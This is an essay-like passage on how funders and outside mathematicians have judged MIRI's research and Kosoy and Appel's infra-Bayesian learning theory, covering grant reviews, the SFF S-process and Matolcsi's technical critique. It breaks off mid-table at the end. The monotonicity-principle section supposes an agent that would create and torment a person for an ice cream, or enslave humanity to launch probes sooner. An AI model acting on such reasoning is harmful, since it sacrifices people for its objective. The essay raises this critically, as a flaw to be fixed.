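Soares did reasonably well on three of the four. He gave the HOL paper only a 10% chance of the good reception it got, and he said he would be quite surprised if reviewers found serious technical flaws in any of the papers. His forecast for Kosoy's draft had the widest spread. He thought its mathematics looked impressive but its prose was worse than the other papers'. He expected most readers to give up on it and those who understood it to think it was "onto something pretty neat". Readers have reacted to the infra-Bayesian posts much as he expected them to react to the draft.

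MIRI also warned that reviewers would probably be unimpressed whether or not it had made substantial progress. If so, their lack of enthusiasm was only weak evidence against that progress. For example, if reviewers had an 80% chance of being unimpressed by real progress and a 95% chance otherwise, their reaction would lower a donor's estimate that the progress was real from 50% to 46%. But a warning of this kind also protects weak research from criticism, and it does not apply to everything the reviewers said, since a gap in a proof is a flaw whatever the reviewer thinks of the subject.

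### The grant that followed

Open Philanthropy decided against the $1.5 million a year and gave MIRI $500,000. It explained that it was uncertain about its own assessment, wanted a wider range of approaches to AI safety, and thought MIRI deserved credit for describing the alignment problem early and in detail. Part of the grant compensated MIRI for the time its senior staff had spent on the review. Open Philanthropy's staff felt they could have made a case for any amount from nothing to $1.5 million a year.

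The reviews held funding down only briefly. Open Philanthropy's *Machine Intelligence Research Institute General Support 2017* announced $3.75 million over three years, or $1.25 million a year. Its *Machine Intelligence Research Institute — General Support (2019)* announced another $2,652,500 over two years, or about $1.33 million a year. Both annual amounts were close to the level the funder had rejected in 2016.

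A review on this scale is hard to justify for a small grant. This one took twelve reviewers, weeks of one programme officer's time and a lot of work by the people under review, and it informed a choice between $500,000 and about $3 million. The largest known grant for Kosoy's agenda is about a tenth of the higher figure. A comparable review of infra-Bayesianism would make financial sense only if a funder were considering a much larger commitment or several funders shared the cost. For less money, a funder could ask two specialists to check one central theorem and its proof.

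### Judging plans and people instead

Without a review, a funder usually has to judge a plan and guess how the project will turn out. In an online discussion of the Long-Term Future Fund, one critic noted that academics instead judge work that already exists. Academics also have more time, there are more of them, and many have spent decades in the field. Yet they still make serious mistakes, and the critic cited a list of 34 cases in which referees had rejected work that later won a Nobel Prize. The critic concluded that a fund with less time and expertise should be modest about its ability to pick good research and should support a wide range of unusual people. The critic also warned that a fund that backs whatever it thinks others will admire could drive away the mavericks who make breakthroughs.

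One of the fund's managers replied that poor work does more harm in a new field than in an established one, because talented people may see it, decide the field is amateurish and stay away. The fund had also deliberately chosen managers with different views, and gave a lot of weight to one manager's strong enthusiasm.

The critic is right that plans are harder to judge than papers, but the argument applies only partly to Kosoy. She and Appel had published the foundations of the theory before any of the known grants for it, so funders could have examined finished mathematics. However, they lacked people who could read it quickly.

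Another critic asked what qualified the same fund's managers to evaluate research. The fund's chair answered that they would consult outside experts when they lacked the knowledge to assess a grant. The critic wanted the fund to find suitable experts for every research proposal, as a journal editor would, and argued that nobody would fund vaccine research just because the team seemed trustworthy and enthusiastic. But there may be very few suitable experts. Even Open Philanthropy found only one external reviewer for the HOL paper, and someone reviewing infra-Bayesianism properly would need to know both reinforcement learning and imprecise probability.

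Funders therefore rely on substitutes, starting with the researcher's track record. There is some evidence that this works. *Mo Putera's Quick takes* highlights the blogger Scott Alexander's conclusion that people with recognisable credentials usually did better in his grants programme than small, scrappy start-ups. One success was a charity whose founder had been to Yale and worked as an engineer at Google. But these grants went to companies and non-profits, where good credentials also help to attract staff and further money, so the results are much weaker evidence about who will prove important theorems.

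A track record in mathematics is also informative only to the extent that others have read the work carefully. When Kosoy applied for her 2020 grant, outside experts had rarely studied her earlier work in detail. The reports on *Optimal Predictors* were an exception, but they were mixed and unpublished. A funder who admired her record was mostly relying on the impressions of other alignment researchers.

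Endorsements have a similar weakness, because a funder can rarely tell whether the endorsers formed their views independently. If four of five endorsers are repeating what they heard from the fifth, the five endorsements are little better evidence than one. Oliver Habryka relied on endorsements for the 2020 grant, and Open Philanthropy seems to have moved towards them too, since its 2019 page lists a committee as the investigator of MIRI's grant, where the 2016 page named a staff member. Asking well-informed people is sensible and takes little effort, but it would help to ask each of them which proofs they had personally worked through.

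Endorsements from people who have studied a subject for years are also hard to interpret. Open Philanthropy noticed that Christiano, who had thought about these problems for longer than its other advisers, was the most optimistic about MIRI's work, and suggested that a deeper understanding might explain this. That is plausible, but selection could also explain it, because people who find a research programme unpromising tend to stop studying it. The few people who understand infra-Bayesianism well are likely to think better of it than the average mathematician would after the same amount of study.

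The 2016 reviews suggest that clear writing is a poor guide to the value of mathematics, although a muddled proposal often means that the applicant is confused. An internal reviewer found *Inductive Coherence* much better written than the average conference paper they reviewed, but did not expect it to be of much use. Soares thought that Kosoy's draft had the worst prose of the four papers but some of the most impressive mathematics.

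When funders rely on clarity, they can also change what researchers do. Zvi Mowshowitz argues that researchers who must constantly justify themselves to funders lose productive time and drift towards work that is easy to explain. He advises donors to support obscure projects they understand, since larger funders will probably overlook them. This is good advice, but only the handful of people who can follow Kosoy's proofs can use it.

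### How the Survival and Flourishing Fund combines opinions

Small trial grants are another way to limit the damage from a bad decision. The Survival and Flourishing Fund has about 40 "speculators" who can make quick grants from a combined budget of roughly $20 million. Applicants need a speculation grant to be guaranteed a place in the main round, so these grants also filter applicants.

A trial grant tests the research only if it produces something the funder can assess before the next decision. Software or a short survey can be finished in that time, but a new theorem may take years, and a mathematician who must show results within six months has a reason to choose an easy problem. CORAL's speculation grant was part of the fund's total for the same round, so it probably reflected one speculator's opinion of the group more than any results the money had produced.

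In its main round, the Survival and Flourishing Fund asks a panel of recommenders to study and discuss the applications. The fund's *SFF-2021-H2 S-process recommendations announcement* explains how it turns their opinions into sums of money. For each application, every recommender specifies a marginal value function, which estimates how much good an extra dollar would do at each level of funding. For example, the first $50,000 might be very valuable because it keeps a researcher employed, while the tenth $50,000 might add little. Recommenders revise these estimates as they talk to one another. The funders then specify how much they value deferring to each recommender, and the process simulates the results of delegating their money in different ways. Recommenders declare conflicts of interest at the start and cannot allocate money to organisations with which they have a conflict.

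Delegation produces different results from a vote or an average. For example, two recommenders might each control $100,000, while a theory group and a policy group could each use $200,000. One recommender thinks a dollar does 10 units of good at the theory group and 6 at the policy group. The other thinks it does none at the theory group and 6 at the policy group. The averages are 5 for the theory group and 6 for the policy group, so a fund that followed them would give the policy group all $200,000. If each recommender spends their own share, the theory group gets $100,000. The real procedure is more complicated, and in 2025 part of the money did follow an average, but the Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF-2022-H1 S-Process recommendations announcement* confirms that the design favours projects that at least one recommender is excited about over those that everyone likes. Funders can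 also make grants that the process did not endorse.

This helps research that few people can read, because one recommender who understands it is enough. But the most enthusiastic recommender often overestimates a project's value. If 12 people independently estimate that value with normally distributed errors, the highest estimate will on average be about 1.6 standard deviations above the truth. Discussion among the recommenders should correct some of this if someone on the panel knows enough to challenge the enthusiast, but with infra-Bayesianism there may be nobody who does.

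### What guides for donors and newcomers say

Mowshowitz was one of the fund's recommenders in 2025, and his list of charities for other donors that year included CORAL. He gave it a confidence level of "High" and rated its funding needs "Medium", meaning that about $250,000 to $2 million could plausibly cover them. In only a few sentences of explanation, he wrote that he believed the work was worth continuing "even if the progress isn't what one might hope", and that he had chosen not to spend the time needed to study the theory.

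"High" here means that Mowshowitz had enough information to be confident that an organisation was at least a good pick. He gave this rating to four of the seven organisations in his section on mathematics, decision theory and agent foundations. He argued that work in this area is worth supporting because few people do it and real progress would be extremely valuable, even though he expected that it would typically make too little progress to matter. That is a reasonable argument for funding a long shot, but it would apply almost equally well to any competent group in the area, so the rating adds little to what a donor already knows about Kosoy and Appel's results.

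Mowshowitz's ratings also don't reflect how closely he looked at the technical work. He gave Focal, a game theory group at Carnegie Mellon University, a confidence level of "Low" after a technical analysis left him unconvinced, though he stressed that he was not at all sure of that analysis. He gave CORAL a higher rating without a technical analysis. Mowshowitz also helped decide the fund's 2025 recommendations, so his entry and the fund's grant to CORAL should not count as two independent endorsements.

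Newcomers to the field are more likely to learn of the learning-theoretic agenda from *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2025* (2025), a yearly survey by the research group Arb Research. The survey estimates that the equivalent of three full-time people work on the agenda, compared with 50 to 100 on methods for monitoring concepts inside AI models. It names Kosoy, Appel (as Diffractor) and Gergely Szucs as researchers. Its listed outputs include two learning-theory papers by members of the core group and posts by Brittany Gelb and Marcus Ogren, so a few other people are at least explaining or extending the theory.

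The survey's compilers acknowledge that they are not specialists in most of the areas they cover and that they spent only about two hours on each entry. The year before, *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2024* (2024) allowed about one hour. It aimed to help funders see what already had money, which its compilers found hard to establish. A reader new to infra-Bayesianism could not get through the founding posts in two hours, let alone check them. The newer survey's compilers also thanked Kosoy, among many others, for her help, so the entry may partly reflect her own account of the work.

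The 2025 survey had errors elsewhere. A reader connected with another research group complained that the group's entry gave invented titles for three of its outputs and listed a critique that did not seem to exist. The survey is a useful directory, but donors should follow an entry's links before relying on it.

*Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2025* lists only one critique of the learning-theoretic agenda, by the mathematician David Matolcsi. He is also the only critic listed for a separate theoretical agenda, on heuristic explanations of how neural networks behave. The review lists four critiques of natural abstractions, another theoretical agenda, which has an estimated one to ten people and studies how different minds come to form the same concepts. The learning-theoretic agenda is more likely to lack critics because hardly anyone has put in the months needed to criticise the work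 properly than because there is little to criticise.

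## What outside mathematicians found after months of reading

The most thorough outside critique of infra-Bayesianism is by David Matolcsi, who trained in pure mathematics. He spent three and a half months studying the theory in SERI MATS, a programme that pairs newcomers to AI safety with experienced researchers, with Kosoy as his mentor. In February 2023 he published a general review, which he called mostly critical, and a technical companion to it. A few others have also studied the original posts closely and written about them. Each account describes one reader's experience in useful detail, but there are too few to generalize from, and the readers were not a random sample.

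### Three and a half months with the theory

Matolcsi chose Kosoy's agenda because it was the most mathematical one in alignment and so the closest to his own training. He later decided this was a poor way to pick a research topic, and he had met other mathematicians making the same choice.

By the end of the programme he still did not think he understood the theory in detail. He reported Kosoy's estimate that only three people in the world fully understood the original posts. A commenter assumed that Kosoy and Appel were two of them and asked who the third was. If the estimate and the assumption are both right, only one person besides the authors could have vouched for the whole theory in early 2023, but the estimate is Kosoy's impression and nobody has tested it.

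Matolcsi's main complaint was that the theory had produced few results. When he first saw the long pages of formulas, he assumed they solved a large part of the problems listed at the start of the posts, but he found mostly definitions, groundwork and conjectures. He could very rarely point to a good property that someone had proved for infra-Bayesian agents but that AIXI lacked or nobody could prove it had. AIXI is Marcus Hutter's mathematical model of an ideal agent, which considers every computable environment and gives simpler ones more weight. Matolcsi compared the two theories problem by problem.

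| Problem with AIXI | Matolcsi's view of infra-Bayesianism in 2023 |
|---|---|
| Nobody can compute its prior, and it learns extremely slowly | Does not try to solve this yet |
| Traps, meaning actions that do irreversible harm | Would need a separate theory |
| Non-realizability | Better than the classical theory, but unclear by how much |
| Games between similar agents | Only the most preliminary results |
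| Newcomb-like problems | Handles them well |
| Reasoning about its own place in the universe | Physicalism is an interesting attempt but a "failed framework" |

He thought traps were AIXI's most serious flaw as a model of a real agent. An agent may never try anything new if it fears that every unfamiliar action might kill it, but a bolder agent may soon destroy itself. Kosoy had ideas about this problem but had not developed them.

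Matolcsi did not blame the authors for the shortage of results. He found the output impressive given that the problems were hard and basically only two people had worked on them for a few years. He also believed Kosoy would agree that there was no strong evidence yet that the framework would prove especially fruitful.

Matolcsi had stronger doubts about the theory's relevance. He asked whether a mathematical theory of ideal agents would have helped British generals predict Napoleon's movements, or helped Napoleon's schoolteacher raise a peaceful citizen. He expected the first dangerous AI systems to be collections of messy heuristics, about as far from any mathematical ideal as Napoleon was. Kosoy hopes either to build advanced AI on principles that people understand, or to develop the theory of deep learning until it explains how real systems approximate the ideal. Matolcsi thought the first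 would come too late and doubted that the second would lead back to infra-Bayesianism. This is mainly a forecast about AI, so his mathematical training gives his opinion no special authority.

He advised newcomers to choose a problem about agents that are part of their environment, try to solve it in their own way, and turn to Kosoy's work once they got stuck. He said anyone set on studying infra-Bayesianism should wait for a more readable textbook, which he had heard was in preparation. He regretted not spending a few weeks on the problems himself before starting on the formalism.

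### A guarantee and its limits

The companion post, *Performance guarantees in classical learning theory and infra-Bayesianism*, gives a short proof that an infra-Bayesian agent can learn any class of "infra-bandits", which are bandit problems with a credal set for each action. Matolcsi calls a hypothesis a law and the adversary Murphy. Murphy knows the agent's policy and picks the allowed distributions that will hurt the agent most in the long run.

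In one of Matolcsi's examples, the law restricts the probability of observation 1 to between 17% and 31% when the agent takes action X. For action Y, the law requires only that observations 2 and 3 be equally likely, so Murphy may produce observation 1 every time. If observation 1 gives the agent a loss of 1 and the others give no loss, the worst-case loss per round is 0.31 for X and 1 for Y.

The agent does not know the law. It plays the action with the lowest average loss so far and occasionally tries the others, less often over time. Murphy can mislead it for a while. For example, Y might give a loss of 0 for 1,000 rounds and then a loss of 1 in every round. After about 450 bad rounds, Y's average loss passes 0.31 and the agent goes back to X. By then the agent has lost only about 0.31 per round, so Murphy has gained nothing from the deception. As the agent's horizon grows, its average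 loss settles at no more than 0.31 and its regret per round shrinks to zero. Kosoy has proved a similar result for environments with a finite number of hidden states, provided the agent can always get from any state to any other.

A mathematician can check the infra-bandit proof in minutes. However, the guarantee allows some foolish behaviour, as Matolcsi showed by adapting his example against the classical theory. In the new version, the agent sees either a 0 or a 1 each round. It loses 10 when it sees a 1 and loses 1 when it plays Y, with no other losses. Its actions do not affect what it sees, so it should always play X. As before, the bad policy plays Y until the observations stop alternating, then plays X forever. If the observations always alternate, this policy loses 6 per round on average, while always playing X would lose 5.

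Under a law that keeps the chance of a 1 within some range, the bad policy still has low regret:

- If the law caps the chance of a 1 below 99%, Murphy cannot keep the pattern going for long. On average, the agent wastes at most 200 rounds on Y, which is negligible over a long life.
- If the law allows a chance of 99% or more, Murphy has a better option than the pattern. Showing as many 1s as possible costs the agent at least 9.9 per round, while the pattern costs it only 6.

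Regret compares worst cases, and in the worst case the bad policy does almost as well as always playing X, so the theorem does not exclude the bad policy.

Matolcsi's argument assumes that the law allows the same range after both actions. If a law allowed anything after Y but only 0s after X, Murphy would continue the pattern to keep the agent playing Y, and the bad policy's regret would be 6 per round. A small change repairs the example. The policy should occasionally try X while the pattern lasts and switch to an ordinary learning method once it breaks. It then has low regret under every infra-bandit law but still plays Y almost all the time if the observations really do alternate, so Matolcsi's conclusion still holds.

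Another of his examples shows an advantage over the classical theory. The losses are the same, but the observation is now 1 in rounds whose number is not divisible by any square larger than 1, and 0 in all others. No classical finite-state hypothesis predicts this sequence, so a classical learner may play Y throughout. An infra-Bayesian learner can have a law that describes part of the pattern, saying that every fourth and every ninth observation is 0 and the rest could be anything. Under that law, Murphy could show a 1 wherever possible, in two thirds of all rounds, and the agent would lose 6.67 per round. Murphy could also produce the true sequence, in which about 61% of observations are 1s. A policy that responded by playing Y would lose 6.08 plus 1, or 7.08, per round. Its regret would be about 0.41 per round, so any agent that learns the law must avoid it.

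The agent needed to know only part of the pattern, which is what Kosoy and Appel wanted from the theory. The theory's practical value depends on whether a manageable list of laws can approximate every environment an agent is likely to meet well enough. Matolcsi doubted that it could, but Kosoy answered that it seemed natural to her to assume a set of hypotheses that is both rich and tractable, partly because deep learning shows that simple algorithms can work across many domains.

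Matolcsi also found that Kosoy's example of a sequence in which every second bit is zero is less decisive than it looks. In 2011, Lattimore, Hutter and Gavane proved that a version of Solomonoff induction, the ideal Bayesian predictor on which AIXI relies, learns to predict those zeros. Matolcsi noted that nobody knew whether it would also learn the right probability if those bits were zero only 80% of the time. But no computer can run Solomonoff induction, so the result is of little help with the limited agents Kosoy has in mind.

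Matolcsi illustrated the remaining weakness with a hot stove. An agent has learned that the stove always burns its hand, and it expects everything it can't explain to go as badly as possible. If enough good things happen that it can't explain, such as the rain stopping or a coin turning up in its pocket, none of its laws fit any more, and the guarantee no longer rules out its touching the stove.

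He considered adding laws that limit how bad the rest of the world can be on average, but could not make them work. A law about fixed periods, such as at least 35 good observations in every 100 rounds, fails if good and bad spells keep getting longer. A law about the agent's whole lifetime could be impossible to test in time. If a stove might burn the agent for half its life and then start turning things to gold, the agent could find out only by spending half its life at the stove.

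Kosoy replied that the agent would touch the stove to explore, and that early chemists may have looked just as foolish before their work led to fertilisers and medicines. Matolcsi answered that this agent had already explored, and that good weather should not undo what it had learned about stoves. Kosoy then agreed that her regret bounds do not rule out the behaviour, though she thought a natural algorithm would touch the stove only if doing so made sense under some plausible hypothesis. She proposed a stricter standard but withdrew it in a follow-up comment after finding a flaw. She tentatively concluded that an infra-Bayesian agent may sometimes have to touch the stove.

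This exchange is more informative than any grant decision because it revealed a specific gap between what the theorems guarantee and what the authors wanted, and Kosoy accepted that the gap exists.

### The monotonicity principle

Matolcsi had the most mixed feelings about infra-Bayesian physicalism, in which an agent cares about which computations the universe runs. He thought its questions were the most interesting in the agenda. He also liked that it offered a solution to a problem it was not designed to solve. An agent that values people may learn that everything is made of atoms and find no "people" in its new description of the world. If it values certain computations instead, its values still make sense when its theory of physics changes.

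The monotonicity principle is a problem because it doesn't let the agent give any computation a value below zero. The agent would therefore rather create and torment a person than do nothing, if a child got an ice cream as a result.

| | Agent that can count suffering as bad | Physicalist agent |
|---|---|---|
| Ice cream | 1 | 1 |
| Torment | −1,000 | 0 |
| Total | −999 | 1 |
| Decision | Refuse | Accept |

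The principle follows from how the original theory determines which computations are running. Ogren (2025) explains in *Non-Monotonic Infra-Bayesian Physicalism* that every hypothesis in that theory allows for the possibility that all computations are already running somewhere. An agent that plans for the worst therefore treats the torment as already existing and concludes that causing it makes nothing worse.

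Kosoy had recognized this problem before Matolcsi's critique. In a review of her own post, written about a year after she published it, she called the conflict with human preferences the strongest objection to the theory. Every solution she knew of required accepting something philosophically strange. She had made little progress on the theory's open problems but had found no new ones, and physicalism was still her best guess about how an agent should reason about a universe that contains it. The AI alignment plan she considered most promising also depended on physicalism.

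Her main defence was that in a finite universe, resources spent on torment can't be spent on happiness. In the ice cream example, if the same resources could support a happy life worth 50, the agent would do better to create that life.

Matolcsi replied that this gives no protection where suffering is useful. The agent could enslave everyone on Earth to build space probes slightly sooner, because reaching more of the universe would let it create more happiness later. He is right, since opportunity cost deters only suffering that wastes resources. Kosoy stressed that she was not proposing to build an AI on these assumptions. She wanted to work out the mathematics first, and accepted that her arguments against the objection could be completely wrong.

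In April 2023, Matolcsi argued in *Infra-Bayesianism naturally leads to the monotonicity principle* that the problem also affects the ordinary theory if harm grows more slowly than the number of identical copies of a victim. Suppose harm grows with the square root of the number of copies, and one copy's torment counts as −1,000. An agent that assumes the worst about places it has never observed, such as the inside of quarks, might assume that a trillion copies are already suffering there. One more victim would add only about −0.0005, which the ice cream easily outweighs. The agent would not assume that extra ice creams exist there, because they would be good news.

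Kosoy answered that this follows only if the agent's uncertainty allows anything to be simulated somewhere. Physicalism includes that assumption because it gives the theory convenient mathematical properties when an agent refines its picture of the world. She suspected that those properties matter for learning but did not know whether they were necessary. Her answer seems to rebut the claim about the ordinary theory, since a law can exclude hidden copies. Matolcsi himself made a similar point to a commenter who thought that an agent expecting the worst would do all kinds of horrible things. He replied that such an agent sees that the chair in its room is still intact and infers that some law protects the chair, so the agent has no reason to break it.

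Ogren's post offers a way to remove the principle from physicalism. It treats a computation as running if the physical history of the universe is consistent with only one answer to it. For example, if someone works out 7 × 9 on a calculator, a history in which the calculator shows 63 is consistent only with the answer 63. The original method kept every possibility from the smallest set of running computations up to all of them. Ogren's method starts from cases where as few computations run as the physics allows, and adds only what the theory's consistency conditions require. An agent can then believe that a particular torment is not happening and give torment a negative value.

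The post gives proofs that the new method always produces a valid hypothesis. If they are right, Matolcsi's most serious objection now applies only to the 2021 version of physicalism, not to the whole approach. But the post had no comments on LessWrong more than a year later, so there is no public sign that anyone has checked the proofs.

### The dispute over Newcomb's problem

Matolcsi's most favourable verdict was on Newcomb-like problems, and it drew the sharpest challenge. *Infra-Bayesianism Distillation* (Larsen, 2022) works through Newcomb's problem with small numbers. One box always contains $1. A predictor called Omega, which is never wrong, has put $100 in a second box only if it expected the agent to take that box alone. The agent does not know what Omega predicted, so it plans for the worst, as if an adversary called Murphy chose the case it faces. The Nirvana trick gives the agent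 an infinite reward whenever its action contradicts the prediction. Murphy wants the agent to do badly, so he never chooses those cases.

| Agent takes | Omega expected one box | Omega expected two | Worst case without the trick | Worst case with the trick |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One box | $100 | $0, contradicts the prediction | $0 | $100 |
| Two boxes | $101, contradicts the prediction | $1 | $1 | $1 |

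Without the trick, the agent takes both boxes. With it, the agent takes one and gets $100.

Chris Leong, a commenter on Matolcsi's review, objected that giving the impossible cases infinite value so that Murphy avoids them is just a less open way of crossing them out by hand. Leong would have been more impressed if the infinite reward had arisen from the theory.

For a single game, the table supports Leong, because the right answer appears only once the two contradictory cases are removed. Larsen also agreed with a commenter that in Newcomb's problem the agent behaves exactly like one that follows evidential decision theory, an older approach that treats a choice as evidence about what Omega predicted. The two theories give different answers in other problems. In one, Omega flips a coin. On tails it asks the agent for $100, and on heads it pays a larger sum, but only to an agent that would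 have paid on tails. When the coin lands tails, the infra-Bayesian agent pays because it still gives weight to the branch that did not happen, while the evidential agent keeps its money.

The first of Kosoy's two answers to Leong was that newer versions of the theory do not need the trick, because they can give the contradictory cases a total probability of zero without adding an infinite reward. This makes the mathematics tidier, but it still excludes those cases.

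Kosoy's second answer was stronger. She thinks these puzzles matter because they show where agents fail to learn. An ordinary reinforcement learner that plays Newcomb's original problem repeatedly does find the best choice, but it can fail to in other repeated games of this kind. An infra-Bayesian learner provably reaches the best reward in every such game that meets a condition called pseudocausality. This is a substantial claim about learning that crossing out cells in a table would not establish. However, Kosoy acknowledged that it sets a standard for algorithms without supplying a practical algorithm. A learner could meet the standard by blindly trying one policy after another, but she wanted one that exploits regularities in its world.

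Pseudocausality roughly means that a policy's outcome cannot depend on what it would have done in situations that never arise. Newcomb's problem violates this if the second box is transparent and Omega fills it only when it expects the agent to take that box alone after seeing it full. The best policy is to take only the second box if it is full and both boxes if it is empty. But Murphy can suppose that Omega expected the agent to take both boxes in either case and left the second one empty. The agent then never sees a full box and can't prove the prediction wrong, so the worst case is $1. Always taking both boxes has the same worst case, so the agent has no reason to prefer the better policy.

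Matolcsi regarded this failure as minor because a little randomness fixes it. For example, suppose Omega fills the box incorrectly 1% of the time. If Omega wrongly expected the agent to take both boxes, the agent would now sometimes see a full box and contradict the prediction, so Murphy avoids that case. The best policy is then worth $99.01, and always taking both boxes is worth $2.

Kosoy leaned towards thinking that agents should not be expected to succeed in the version without randomness. A learner has to discard a hypothesis when it sees something impossible under that hypothesis, but to succeed here it must keep following a plan based on it. Leong expected a good learner to succeed anyway. Kosoy suspected that an impossibility theorem would settle the matter but did not have one. She later corrected herself about physicalism, saying that a physicalist agent would take one box if the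 transparent problem were repeated, although it could still fail in more complicated cases.

Leong decided that he and Kosoy disagreed too deeply about philosophy to make studying the theory more closely worthwhile. His objection therefore comes from a careful outsider who had not worked through the formalism. It was still useful because it led Kosoy to clarify which claim she was making and which condition it requires.

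### How far a few readers can be trusted

The other detailed reading from the early years, adamShimi's *Infra-Bayesianism Unwrapped* (2021), aims to guide readers through the original posts, not to judge whether they succeed. adamShimi said he did not know the relevant mathematics well enough to follow everything without switching between some twenty Wikipedia pages. To make progress, he assumed that only finitely many outcomes are possible, which reduces most of the difficult objects to ordinary geometry. He explained most of the conditions in the definition of an infradistribution, but asked readers to take one on trust because he did not know exactly where the proofs used it.

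His reading is good evidence about how clearly the posts are written. For example, he found that the post on decision theory never says outright that its main construction produces infradistributions, so readers have to work out how it connects with the previous post. His reading is much weaker evidence about whether the results are correct, because he did not go through every proof and was not sure he understood every result.

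His simplified explainer also contains a slip about the transparent version of Newcomb's problem. He writes that Omega fills the box for an agent that always takes both, when Omega would leave it empty. His conclusion that the problem violates pseudocausality is still right, but the error remained even though Kosoy and Appel had answered all of his questions and commented on the post.

Nearly all the close readers depended on the authors in some way. Kosoy mentored Matolcsi. *Interpreting Quantum Mechanics in Infra-Bayesian Physicalism* (Szucs, 2024) applied the theory to physics, but Kosoy suggested the question and contributed several of the core ideas. Szucs nevertheless described the framework as "still somewhat tentative".

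Readers who have such help get much further than they would alone, but they also tend to adopt the author's views on which problems matter and which objections have been answered. This makes Matolcsi's criticisms more credible than his praise. He had good reason to be generous to a mentor who had spent months answering his questions, but he still advised newcomers to look elsewhere. He gave little argument for approving of the theory's treatment of Newcomb's problem, and Leong found a weakness in that treatment that the review had not discussed.

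Self-selection probably makes the published reviews more favourable too. Larsen had the impression that most people who try to read the original posts give up. Some may have stopped because they thought the approach was mistaken, but people who stop after a few pages rarely publish a review. Those who continue tend to like abstract mathematics and to think it could help with alignment. adamShimi pointed out that this belief is controversial among alignment researchers, many of whom would welcome mathematical guarantees but doubt that anyone can find them.

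Matolcsi hoped someone would write a follow-up within one or two years. He wanted to know whether the theory had produced more concrete results, whether anyone understood its guarantees in general environments better, and whether physicalism could do without the monotonicity principle. LessWrong's *Infra-Bayesianism* list of posts, which runs to the end of 2025, includes no such follow-up. But Ogren has proposed an answer to the question about physicalism, and Kosoy and her co-authors have since proved further regret bounds.

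Most later posts by other people explain the theory. In March 2023 John Wentworth offered $500 for an explanation in the language of game theory, and he announced the result that May. In August Lorxus published a new explanation of about 12,000 words. Brittany Gelb's series followed in 2025. *Against Infrabayesianism*, a critical post from July of that year, takes about a minute to read. More people can now learn the basics without Kosoy's help, but nobody has published another critical review based on months of study.

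## What the authors have put before academic referees

Matolcsi and the other close readers chose to study the theory, and most of them had Kosoy's help. Academic referees are more independent, because a conference picks them and they can recommend rejection. Two papers have passed peer review at the Conference on Learning Theory (COLT), one of the leading conferences on the mathematics of machine learning, and appear in its proceedings. *Regret Bounds for Robust Online Decision Making* (Appel and Kosoy, 2025) extends an existing theory of learning from rewards to cover hypotheses that are credal sets. *Ambiguous Online Learning* (Kosoy, 2026) studies a learner that may give several answers to a question at once.

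The authors' other main works on the theory are forum posts, a thesis and a preprint, which is a paper that authors post online without waiting for referees.

| Date | Work | Form | Subject |
|---|---|---|---|
| By 2016 | *Optimal Predictors* (Kosoy) | Draft, unpublished when experts reviewed it | A forerunner, on probabilities for mathematical claims |
| August 2020 | Founding posts (Kosoy and Appel) | Forum posts | Infradistributions, updating, Newcomb-like problems |
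| 2021 | *Infra-Bayesian physicalism* (Kosoy and Appel) | Forum posts | Agents that reason about which computations the universe runs |
| May 2024 | *Imprecise Multi-Armed Bandits* (Kosoy) | Master's thesis, Hebrew University of Jerusalem | Bandits with a credal set for each arm |
| June–July 2025 | *Regret Bounds for Robust Online Decision Making* (Appel and Kosoy) | Refereed paper, COLT 2025 | A general theory of regret with credal sets |
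| June–July 2026 | *Ambiguous Online Learning* (Kosoy) | Refereed paper, COLT 2026 (preprint June 2025) | Prediction with sets of answers |
| October 2026 | *On the Computational Tractability of Robust Bandits* (Kosoy and Pathak) | Preprint | Which of these bandit problems a computer can solve quickly |

The refereed papers cover only one part of the theory, which is how well a learner can do when each hypothesis allows a range of possibilities. Their hypotheses use credal sets or plain sets of answers, without the scale factors and constants that turn a credal set into an infradistribution. They do not use the infra-Bayesian update rule, and neither introduction contains the word "infra-Bayesian". Referees therefore had no reason to check the 2020 proofs about infradistributions, the results on Newcomb's problem, or physicalism. Aryal and colleagues cited the authors' 2020 work when they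 described the update rule in their 2026 workshop paper.

The update rule has some outside support. Kosoy told Filan in the 2022 interview that the economists Gilboa and Schmeidler had already considered an equivalent rule. They described it in terms of how an agent ranks its policies, while Kosoy and Appel used convex sets and a matching way of assigning values to payoffs. If the rules are equivalent, this part of the foundations is less original than it looks but also less likely to be wrong.

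Physicalism has no such support, and it would be hard to submit to a learning-theory conference as it stands. Kosoy said in the same interview that the physicalism article did not prove any loss bounds, which would limit how much worse an agent does than one that already knows which universe it is in. She thought simple bounds were achievable, for example when the agent can find out which universe it is in through an experiment that adds almost nothing to its loss. But in 2021 a referee would have found mostly definitions and their properties, and no guarantees about an agent's performance.

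### A credal set for every arm

Kosoy wrote the thesis *Imprecise Multi-Armed Bandits* under Shai Shalev-Shwartz, a well-known learning theorist. It starts from a weakness in the usual models of bandit problems. The simplest models assume that each arm's average reward never changes. Others let an adversary change the rewards from round to round, but if there are infinitely many arms, each round's reward must vary with the arm in a regular way. Kosoy requires only that the set of possible outcomes vary regularly with the arm, and lets the adversary choose freely within that set.

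One of her examples is a city that adjusts its traffic lights every day. The residents of one neighbourhood drive either to the beach or to the cinema. The expected total number of trips is constant, but the split depends on the weather, the films showing and perhaps the lights themselves. Suppose each light has a one-minute cycle, with 40 seconds of red on the beach road and 20 on the cinema road. Drivers then wait an average of 13.3 seconds on the way to the beach and 3.3 on the way to the cinema, so the worst case is that everyone goes to the beach. With 30 seconds of red on both roads, the average wait is 7.5 seconds wherever people go. The learner can therefore find a setting with a good worst case without predicting the split, though in the full example it also has to learn how much traffic crosses these roads.

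Regret over *N* rounds is *N* × *V* minus the learner's expected total reward, where *V* is again the best worst-case reward per round for someone who knows the true hypothesis. The thesis calculates regret against the most damaging adversary the hypothesis permits, and this adversary may remember every earlier round.

Kosoy's algorithm, IUCB, adapts a standard method called "upper confidence bound", which gives each option the benefit of the doubt until the evidence counts against it. It works in cycles:

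1. Among the hypotheses that the evidence has not ruled out, find the one that promises the highest worst-case reward.
2. Play the arm that is best under that hypothesis, again and again, and average the outcomes.
3. Stop when the average is informative enough to rule out a large share of the remaining hypotheses.
4. Discard the hypotheses that fit the average badly, and start a new cycle.

The true hypothesis almost certainly survives each cycle, so the promised reward is at least *V*. If the arm delivers that reward, the learner has no regret. If it does not, the outcomes contradict the optimistic hypothesis and the learner discards it along with many others. This can happen only a limited number of times before the remaining hypotheses are nearly indistinguishable in the ways that matter.

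Ignoring constants and logarithms, the bound is *R* × *D*<sub>Z</sub>² × *D*<sub>W</sub><sup>5/6</sup> × √*N* / *S*, plus a term *D*<sub>Z</sub>² × *C* that does not grow with *N*.

| Parameter | Meaning | Does regret have to depend on it? |
|---|---|---|
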